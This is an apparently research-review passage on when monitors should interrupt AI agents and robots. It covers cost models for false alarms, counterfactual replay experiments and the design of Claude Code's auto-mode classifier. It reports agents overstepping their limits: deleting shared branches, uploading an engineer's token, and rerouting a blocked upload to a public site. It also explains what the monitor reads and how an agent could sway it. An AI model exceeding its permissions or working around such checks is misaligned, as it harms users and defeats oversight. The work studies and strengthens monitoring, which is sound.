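Different failure rates don't explain why rollback helped while intervening on MiniMax hurt. About 48% of runs failed in the rollback experiment, compared with 36% for MiniMax on HotPotQA. If 48% of MiniMax's runs had failed, intervening would still lose about 12 percentage points at its pooled recovery and disruption rates. The rollback system recovered about 44% of failures and disrupted no successful runs, so it would still gain about 16 points if only 36% of runs failed.

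False interventions are a more important difference. With no disruptions, the threshold d/(r + d) is zero, so intervening helps no matter how rarely the policy fails. The telemetry monitor would not have had this advantage. Suppose it triggered the rollbacks with its measured 54% detection rate and 17% false-alarm rate, and a general instruction to check the work recovered 36% of the failures it caught. It would gain about 9 points from recoveries, but would lose about 9 points if every false alarm spoiled a good run.

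Scoring also favours the checks, because a correct total is a large part of success in those tasks and the check verifies the total just before the agent delivers its answer, whereas the critic has to predict the outcome from a partial run. HotPotQA also penalises answers in the wrong form. After one intervention, an agent that would have answered a yes-or-no question correctly returned a line of code instead, and this counted as a disruption.

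The checks also identify a definite error, whereas the critic's standard warning is only that the action may lead to failure. Jin and colleagues found that this matters on several benchmarks. They returned error messages to the agent and allowed up to three further attempts. On HotPotQA questions with the source text supplied, these retries corrected 63.5% of failures that had produced an error signal and 1.8% of those that had not. On a spreadsheet benchmark the gap was small, 21.5% against 17.4%, because fixing one error seldom made the whole workbook correct.

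This kind of feedback also did little harm. In 96 comparisons across models, skills and benchmarks, it never lowered a score by five points or more. However, many of the rescues only corrected the format of an answer, and 89% of the remaining failures showed no visible sign of error. A monitor that responds only to definite errors avoids most false interventions but cannot help with those failures.

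In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared five interventions on the same tasks, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop; AppWorld, which tests the use of everyday apps; and Mind2Web Replay, which uses recorded web tasks. AgentGuard gives warnings based on fixed rules, AgentForesight predicts failure from the run so far, AgentFixer combines rules with a language model's judgements, and Wink suggests corrections. Sentry, their own system, asks the agent to replace invalid actions. For other problems, such as loops, it retrieves advice that has worked in similar situations.

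| Intervention | WebShop (average reward) | AppWorld (checks passed) | SWE-bench Lite (tasks solved) | Mind2Web Replay (steps completed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% |
| AgentGuard | 0.258 | 25.1% | 22% | 45.0% |
| AgentForesight | 0.168 | 24.2% | 24% | 43.0% |
| AgentFixer | 0.171 | 26.7% | 22% | 68.7% |
| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 18% | 37.0% |
| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% |

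Wink had the second-best result on WebShop but did worse than no intervention on Mind2Web Replay. The same intervention can also help in one task and hurt in another within a single benchmark. AgentGuard's rule-based warning about an unchanged page got the agent out of a search loop in one shopping task. In another, the page was unchanged because the agent was correctly selecting product options, but the warning prompted it to leave the page, and it then bought the item without those options.

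When Ji and colleagues removed the step in which Sentry checks whether help is needed, the WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent earned without any intervention. On AppWorld, the result fell from 38.5% to 23.7%, also below the baseline. The advice that helped a struggling agent therefore seems to have harmed one that was making progress. The comparison between Sentry and rival methods is less certain than this result, because Ji and colleagues had a stake in Sentry and ran the rival methods themselves.

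Intervening on a real error can still be a false intervention, because agents often correct themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks without help. Among recoveries with clear start and end points, half took at most two steps on computer tasks and at most three on web tasks. On computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%, so a rule that intervenes at every error may become less useful as models improve.

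Waiting can be harmful if the agent doesn't recover, so Duan and colleagues trained a method to predict which errors would remain unresolved. It identified 59% to 75% of them, depending on the model. About three in ten of the errors it flagged were ones the agent went on to fix itself.

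## Experiments that replay the moment of the alarm

Chance differences between separate attempts at a task make the effect of an intervention hard to measure. In a simulator, researchers can avoid much of this problem by saving the complete state of a run at one moment, restoring it many times, and trying different responses. Any consistent difference in the outcomes then comes from the response. This method, called counterfactual replay, also shows how an interrupted run would have ended without the intervention.

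### Saving, restoring and branching

*RESCUE* applies the method to two vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Each policy first makes an ordinary run of up to 220 steps. The simulator saves the state each time the policy plans its next movements, which is every 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and every 10 for π0.5. The experiment then continues from the saved states in two ways, either letting the policy carry on or running a fixed recovery script before the policy resumes. In the script, the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and lets go of what it holds, then pulls back and settles, which uses 20 or 30 of the remaining steps.

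The researchers ran four continuations, or branches, for each state and response, and 16 where the first four left it unclear whether the state was recoverable. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ. In total, they produced 128,340 branches from 1,562 runs, 262 of which failed. They did not need branches for stopping and starting again, because its effect can be calculated from the average result of a fresh attempt.

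The comparison is valid only if the restored state matches the original, so the researchers replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random numbers. The robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly every time. However, a stricter test showed that in tasks with simulated sensor noise, the policy received different observations in the branches than in the original run. The researchers corrected this and reran the affected branches.

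Replay is less exact for language-model agents, which may write something different each time they continue from the same state. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore adds a placebo. Canale and Soulis replace one action in a recorded run and let the agent continue five times, then restore the same state and let it continue five times from its original action. They count only the difference in success between the two sets as the effect of the intervention. When they replayed failed runs from random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

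### The last recoverable moment

An alarm can save a run only while some available response still works. *RESCUE* defines the last recoverable moment as the latest saved state from which some response has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining steps. It estimates that chance cautiously, so that a few lucky branches don't make a hopeless state count as recoverable.

Whether a moment is recoverable depends on the response as well as the state. In the main tests, the policies attempted 481 altered versions of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The researchers also tested OpenVLA-OFT on the unaltered tasks, adding noise to its movements to weaken it. The table shows how many failed runs had a recoverable moment under each response.

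| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

A failed run is recoverable by continuing if most branches from some state in it succeed, which can happen when the failure was partly bad luck. Nearly all failures under moderate noise were recoverable this way, but only 14 of the 66 failures on the altered tasks were. Adding the script as a second option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, an alarm at any point would not have given the robot an even chance of success with either response.

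In the 13 failures that were recoverable either way, the script also moved the last recoverable moment later by a median of 40 steps. Under added noise it made fewer failures recoverable, perhaps because it uses steps on a manoeuvre that the policy did not need.

The last moment at which continuing could still succeed often passes before anything looks wrong. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, it came a median of 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp the object and 34 steps before the robot dropped it, where those events occurred. Every monitor that *RESCUE* tested raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the recoverable failures it flagged. This alone doesn't prove that the monitors have poor timing, since an alarm at a random step would also come too late in about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

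Coding agents show a similar gap. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) continued 47 coding runs many times from saved points and found that the step that decided the failure came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In one 51-step run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the decisive step was step 12 and the point of no return was step 20. The first explicit sign of failure appeared at step 35, so a monitor that waited for it would have intervened 15 steps after the point of no return.

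*Failure as a Process* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by labelling recorded runs instead of replaying them. According to a summary of its results in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), half of 1,184 failed command-line runs contained their decisive error by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12 and first showed visible failure around step 16. These labels are weaker evidence than replay because they record only that the agent never recovered by itself, and an intervention after step 12 might still have succeeded.

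### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a run early saves time even when the run can no longer succeed. *RESCUE* calculates how many false alarms this saved time can offset when every alarm stops the robot and starts a new attempt. It puts resets and robot steps on one scale, where a reset counts as 1 and a median successful run counts as 0.1. For OpenVLA-OFT, each step then counts as about 0.00103.

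A run that fails ends with a reset and a new attempt anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the steps that the robot would have wasted. A false alarm is much dearer. It adds a reset and a whole new attempt, which may itself fail, and saves only the steps that the good run still needed. At break-even, the savings equal the losses:

p·d·c·(T − t) = (1 − p)·f·[1 + C − c·(S − u)].

On the left, p is the failure prevalence, d the share of failures with an alarm, c the cost of a step, T the length of a failed run and t the average step of a correct alarm. On the right, f is the false-alarm rate, C the average cost of completing a task without a monitor, S the average length that the interrupted good runs would have had, and u the average step of a false alarm. Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

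f* = p·d·c·(T − t) / ((1 − p)·[1 + C − c·(S − u)]).

The recovery and disruption rates in the previous experiments count only tasks won and lost, but this formula also includes the time and resets spent on them.

One monitor in *RESCUE* measures the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between two planning points. The researchers set its threshold to target a 5% false-alarm rate. It gave the following results on new runs:

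| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence (p) | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm (d) | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed run (T) | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Average step of a correct alarm (t) | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Average step of a false alarm (u) | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Natural length of the interrupted good runs (S) | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
| Cost per completed task without a monitor (C) | 0.297 | 0.255 |
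| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets, and a false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets. It takes almost 14 correct alarms to pay for one false one. The break-even rate is

f* = (0.1372 × 0.879 × 0.0897) / (0.8628 × 1.241) ≈ 1.01%.

In 1,000 runs, about 121 correct alarms would save 10.8 resets, enough to offset nine false alarms among the 863 good runs. But the monitor would raise about 63 false alarms, adding 78 resets. Counting resets run by run, the researchers found that acting on the monitor's alarms added 0.0835 resets per completed task (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139).

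### Good detection scores and higher costs

A better detector would help, but its false alarms would still have to be rare. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.8% to 3.3% of good OpenVLA-OFT runs or 2.0% to 2.4% of good π0.5 runs. The exact figure depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted. A monitor with a conformal threshold that only just met a 5% limit on false alarms would therefore do more harm than good in these tests, even if it never missed a failure.

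Real monitors can also raise more false alarms than intended. The researchers built a monitor in the style of SAFE and set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on unseen tasks. Acting on the alarms added about 0.5 resets per completed task. For π0.5, another monitor measured the disagreement among eight sampled movements. Its false-alarm rate was 2.3%, roughly the tolerable limit for a monitor that detects every failure. It missed some failures, so its estimated cost was still slightly higher than without intervention.

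The researchers then tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%. In five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the resulting threshold was so strict that no alarm sounded in the test. None of the other three showed a clear reduction in cost.

Most of these monitors would seem worth using if judged only by standard detection measures. *RESCUE* scored 15 combinations of monitor and test condition on five measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. But none of the 15 combinations was clearly better on cost than never intervening. The verdicts overlap heavily, so they are not 75 independent tests, but the contrast is hard to dismiss.

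Part of the explanation is that every failure in the data lasted the full 220 steps, so a counter that only recorded the length of each run reached an AUROC of 1.000. The hand-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when it used only the early part of each run. Even a timer added fewer resets. Stopping every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 added only 0.0038 resets per task, which is compatible with no increase.

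A monitor that was given access to the outcomes passed the cost test in all four conditions where the researchers tried it, so the test can be passed. Monitors without that access did better when failures were common. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the SAFE-style monitor lowered costs in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

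The false-alarm rate a monitor can have before it does more harm than good rises only slowly as failures become more common, because a new attempt is then also more likely to fail. Under the strongest noise, where 58% of runs failed, even a monitor that caught every failure in time could raise false alarms on only about 10% of good runs before doing net harm. The hand-movement monitor had a rate of 9.7% under that noise and did much more harm than good, because it missed some failures and flagged others late.

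### When a failure does damage

These results depend on how much harm a failure does. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* are timeouts, so a missed failure wastes up to 220 steps and breaks nothing. A reset, by contrast, counts as ten typical successful runs. The researchers chose that ratio rather than measuring it in a deployment. They also tested other ratios, and the hand-movement monitor still produced a net loss with OpenVLA-OFT when a reset counted as only two successful runs. At that ratio, the formula gives a break-even rate of about 4%, still below the measured 7.25%.

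Damage changes the result more than the price of time does. *RESCUE* does not calculate this case, but its formula extends easily. Suppose every failure that nobody stops does damage worth one extra reset, and every correct alarm comes early enough to prevent it. A correct alarm with OpenVLA-OFT then saves 1.090 resets instead of 0.090. Completing a task without a monitor also becomes dearer, by p/(1 − p) = 0.159 resets, which raises the cost of a false alarm to 1.400. The break-even rate becomes

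f* = (0.1372 × 0.879 × 1.0897) / (0.8628 × 1.400) ≈ 10.9%.

This break-even rate is above the measured 7.25%, so the same alarms would now be worth acting on. Damage of about 0.6 resets per failure would be enough to make them so. For π0.5, the break-even rate rises only to about 5.5%, below the measured 7.04%, because the monitor catches barely half of the failures. The damage would have to reach about 1.4 resets per failure before those alarms were worth acting on.

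The assumption about timing is generous, because the average correct alarm came at step 133. If the damage is as bad as one reset, the monitor breaks even only if about 64% of the correct alarms with OpenVLA-OFT come in time to prevent it. *RESCUE* therefore makes a good case against stopping and resetting when failures only waste time, but it doesn't settle whether robots that can break things or hurt people should do so.

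### Cheaper interventions

The other way to raise the break-even rate is to make false alarms less harmful. When the researchers had the same alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra harm fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. On the altered tasks, still no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a lighter correction: after an alarm, the robot keeps moving while the policy rewrites the rest of the plan. The monitor predicts how the scene should change as the robot carries out its planned movements, and raises an alarm when the camera shows something else. In simulated household tasks, the complete system succeeded in 36.1% of runs, compared with 27.6% when the policy replanned at fixed intervals about equally often. Of the 8.5-point gain, 3.9 points came from using alarms to time the replanning,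 and the rest came from a better way of rewriting the plan and a memory of earlier progress.

Their policy fails in most runs, however, so the result may not carry over to one that usually succeeds.

Canale and Soulis measured the harm from false alarms directly. Their agents handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Another language model, the supervisor, sees the run so far before each action that the agent can't undo, and may replace one such action per run. The supervisor doesn't know how the run will end. The table gives effects as changes in success rate from the placebo, in percentage points.

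| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Effect on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Luna interrupted almost a third of the good runs but did no measurable harm. Most of the false interventions only replaced one refund or email with another, and the agent went on to finish the task. Canale and Soulis apply a 5-point penalty for each interruption. With that penalty and these effects, the benefit of GPT-6 Luna's interventions would outweigh the penalties if more than about 3% of runs failed.

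The good runs were unusually robust, though, because Canale and Soulis kept only those that succeeded in at least 80% of replays. This excludes the fragile successes that a needless intervention is most likely to spoil. There were also only 25 good runs, all from one simulated environment, so rare but serious harm could easily go unnoticed.

The supervisors' results also depended on when they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it saw a whole failed run and could choose where to replace an action, and by 30.6 points when it supervised live. During live supervision, it tended to intervene early and make the agent look something up, but the agent could still make the same mistake later.

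### Equal risk, opposite actions

Every alarm discussed so far has triggered the same response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure score is a poor guide to choosing between responses, because it predicts only what happens if the agent continues. In their experiments on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent can continue, hand over to a more capable controller, or quit. It gains 1 point for success, loses 1 for failure and gets 0 for quitting, with 0.01 deducted for each step and 0.05 for a handover.

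Two moments can carry the same risk of failure but call for different actions. Suppose that at both moments the agent is certain to fail after ten more steps, so continuing is worth −1.10. At the first, the stronger controller would finish the task in ten steps, so handing over is worth 0.85 and the agent should do it. At the second, the agent has already done something irreversible and the stronger controller would fail too, so handing over is worth −1.15 and the agent should quit.

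Zhang and colleagues call the expected result of intervening at a given moment the intervention value. Its advantage is

advantage = value of intervening − value of continuing.

If these are the only two options, the monitor should intervene whenever the advantage is positive. If quitting is possible too, it has to compare all three values.

To find out how often the problem occurs, Zhang and colleagues restored saved moments from the runs of two small language models and tried three responses at each: continuing, handing over to a stronger controller (a planner built into the simulation), and quitting. Among moments with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Moments that favored handing over and moments that favored quitting were mixed across the whole range of scores. Each response ran only once per moment, but when the researchers repeated continuing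 and handing over five times on 72 moments, the best response changed in only 4.2% of them.

### Changing only the training label

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on different labels, always with the same 26 features of the run so far, such as the number of steps taken and the agent's stated confidence. They also used the same procedure to turn the predicted number into a decision, except in the last row of the table. They measured regret, the result of the best response minus the result of the chosen one, so zero is perfect.

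| What the predictor learned to estimate | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over succeeds | 0.124 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 |
| Values of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 |

Replacing the failure label with the value of handing over removed about four fifths of the regret in a test where most of the saved moments came early in a run. In a second test, with six moments spread through each run, the same change lowered regret from 0.295 to 0.098.

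The advantage, which is the value of handing over minus the value of continuing, does worse than the value of handing over alone because it doesn't show whether the run can still succeed. If both controllers would succeed in ten steps, continuing is worth 0.90 and handing over 0.85. If both would fail, the values are −1.10 and −1.15. The advantage is −0.05 in both cases, but the agent should quit only in the second.

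These large gains depend on a planner that can rescue many runs. When Zhang and colleagues cut the planner off after two or three steps, every single-number label based on handing over did worse on average than the failure label. Only the predictor that estimated both values still did better than the failure label. A developer who changes the intervention would therefore probably have to collect new labels.

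### Why recalibration cannot help

Recalibration adjusts a failure score so that, for example, 80% of the moments with a score of 0.8 lead to failure. The usual methods change the scores but not their order. Suppose recalibration turns scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95. A threshold between the last two scores picks out the same moment before and after recalibration. Two moments that need opposite responses but have the same score will still have the same score afterwards.

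The measurements agree with the argument. Recalibrating the agent's own confidence lowered its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret at 0.318. Another recalibration method, which can merge neighbouring scores, raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the failure score an unfair advantage by choosing its thresholds using the test outcomes. Its regret was still 0.275, compared with 0.110 for a controller that estimated the results of the different responses without seeing those outcomes.

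The argument applies only to rules that compare a score with freely chosen thresholds. Accurate probabilities are still useful in a cost calculation such as the break-even formula. The failure probability is also enough to decide when to intervene if the intervention works equally well everywhere.

### The test on 300 new tasks

Zhang and colleagues next ran the controllers live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where they could hand control to the language model GPT-5.4. They had trained the controllers on replayed handovers to the same model and changed nothing during the test.

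| Rule | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Failure score | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Estimated value of each response | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

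The controller that estimated values handed over 105 tasks and completed 135, while the one that used a failure score handed over 144 and completed 112. Handing every task to GPT-5.4 produced only 120 successes, so the weaker agent must have solved some tasks that GPT-5.4 did not, and handing those over was a false intervention.

The average results are less impressive. The best controller scores 0.020, barely better than quitting at the first decision, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference. The score is low partly because a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. If failures carried no penalty beyond the deductions for steps and handovers, the same runs would score about 0.29 with estimated values and 0.21 with the failure score, so the ranking of these two doesn't depend on the penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't show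 how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit.

### Where the gain was small

The advantage over the failure score shrank on three other benchmarks, including ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Intervention | Regret, failure score | Regret, estimated values |
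|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A planner takes over | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld | Three correct actions, then the agent resumes | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K | The same model checks its answer | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA | The same model checks its answer | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The HotpotQA difference is compatible with no gain. Good timing can't help much if the intervention seldom works, and a model that checks its own answer may repeat its mistake. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the check with one that always returned the correct answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. They suggest that on GSM8K the main limit was the weak intervention, whereas on HotpotQA the failure score already contained more of the information needed to decide whether to intervene.

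However, this test can't show that the failure score lacks information. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −0.5, and running the check subtracts 0.1. If the failure probability is p, continuing has an expected score of 1 − 1.5p, while a check that always works gives 0.9. Checking is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%, so the best choice depends only on p. Any remaining gain must come from estimating p more accurately or acting on it more accurately.

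A small trial on ALFWorld is consistent with the GSM8K result. When the small language models reflected or replanned on their own, the repair succeeded in at most three of eight saved moments and did better than continuing without it in at most one. Every controller trained on these results learned to quit.

Replay also takes time during development. On ALFWorld, running both the continuation and the handover took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. In a separate test with four possible responses, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the additional branches when they chose those where the predictor was least certain.

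A greater obstacle is that many real environments can't be restored, for instance after an agent has sent an email. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by using judgements as labels. They used GPT-5.5 to label selected actions in recorded coding runs according to whether an intervention would have helped, given how the run continued. People who checked the labels rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. A small monitor trained on the rest raised task completion by up to 14% on 50 software repair tasks, so such labels can be useful. But Zhao and colleagues point out that their labels are not measured differences between responses.

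## Developers' reports on monitors for coding and research agents

Researchers can't restore a company's live systems to replay a coding agent's mistakes, so developers of these agents rely instead on actions from real sessions that people have labelled safe or dangerous, a staged test of human reviewers, and figures from everyday use. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they are measuring.

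### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and uses outside services for a programmer. In its original mode, it stops to ask permission before most of these actions. Nearly all the actions are harmless, so if each request counts as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is close to 100%.

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. A reviewer who read every request closely would also accept nearly all of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are more informative. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed commands that can start any program.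 A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Frequent interruptions also led some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to switch off a safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company had set Codex to allow every command beginning with "python" automatically, which lets the agent run almost anything. F-16 pilots were likewise expected to switch off their safeguard after a single false fly-up.

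### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's examples of what it should block come from an internal log of incidents in which agents did more than the user wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

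Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. The agent is trying to help and its reasoning looks normal, so the classifier has to compare the action with what the user asked for. More than twenty rules describe what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company, turning off logging, and searching for passwords that the user didn't supply. The monitor draws on past failures through written rules instead of training labels. Developers can add a rule after a single incident, and users can read the rules and change most of them.

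Many actions skip the classifier. The agent can read and search files without a check because these actions can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Users can also exempt specific commands, such as one that formats code. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode ignores any exemption broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

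This sorting spares much ordinary work from false alarms, because actions that skip the check can't cause them. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that a narrow exemption can still let through a command with a destructive option attached. Users can close that gap by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

### A fast check and a careful one

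The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same text with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

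Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out of the company.

| | False alarms on employees' actions | Overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The monitor blocks an action only if both stages flag it, as with FIPER's "both" rule, so the second stage can only remove alarms. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous and these rates apply, then in 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one dangerous action that the first stage caught.

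Even then, most of the remaining alarms would be false, because the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. For half the alarms to be correct, about one action in 200 would have to be dangerous.

### The uncertainty in 52 cases

A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

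The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate is based on far more data. If the actions were independent, the sampling error would be about a tenth of a percentage point. But the actions all came from Anthropic's staff, whose projects and habits may differ from its customers'.

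In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct these mistakes by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Requiring clearer consent would catch more of these actions but would also block more that the user wanted. Independent researchers have since tested auto mode on ambiguous requests like this.

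### What the classifier reads

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or what the commands return. The explanations are excluded because an agent could use them to get something approved, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Commands can return web pages or files that contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, known as a prompt injection, and these can't influence a classifier that never reads them.

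Anthropic also tested showing the classifier more or less information. Adding the agent's explanations and the command results made it worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked things users had plainly requested, because it wasn't shown their requests.

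The classifier doesn't see command results. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it guessed. Anthropic accepts some errors of this kind because withholding the results helps protect against prompt injection.

The agent itself still reads outside content, so a separate detector scans that content for hijacking attempts. If the detector finds something suspicious, it only adds a warning to what the agent reads. Anthropic responds similarly when an agent delegates part of a task to another agent. The classifier reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back, and if it flags a problem, it attaches a warning without discarding the work. In both cases, the agent still has everything it needs to continue after a false alarm.

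### Why a retry makes a false alarm cheap

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. In one case inside the company, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

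According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a third of good sessions with 100 checked actions would contain at least one. Long tasks would seldom finish if each false alarm ended the session instead.

As a rough calculation, suppose only one checked action in 10,000 is dangerous. The classifier then raises about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action it blocks. Blocking is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than 48 retries cause. Because the response is mild, each false alarm leads only to a retry, which may take a minute, whereas losing a production database can occupy a whole team for days. False alarms were far more disruptive in the robot tests of *RESCUE*, where each one forced a complete restart.

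The estimate assumes that retries work. Anthropic states that the agent "usually finds an alternative path" but gives no figure, and an alternative can be slower or worse. Sometimes there is no alternative, so the system hands control to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms were independent, the chance of one on each of three given consecutive actions would be about one in 16 million. Three denials in a row are therefore much more likely to mean that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

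Longer sessions are more likely to reach the limit of 20. If 0.4% of checked actions raise false alarms, those alone would reach it after about 5,000 checked actions on average. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is no user to ask, so reaching either limit ends the process.

A false stop wastes more time when the research task is long. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. If the classifier had wrongly stopped it at 11 p.m., the agent would have lost most of the night, even though a person might have needed only a few seconds to clear the false alarm.

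### Repeated false alarms and missing context

Many false alarms arise because the classifier lacks information about which systems belong to the company. By default, it treats only the project folder and its connected repositories as trusted. Anthropic says the classifier may therefore block an upload to a team's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to a list of trusted destinations. Listing the company's code repositories and main internal services resolves the most common false alarms. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft the list.

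A list of trusted destinations helps the classifier distinguish routine uploads from leaks. Unlike raising the threshold, this can remove false alarms without making the classifier more lenient towards unknown destinations. However, if the list includes a destination that the company shouldn't have trusted, the classifier would allow real leaks to it.

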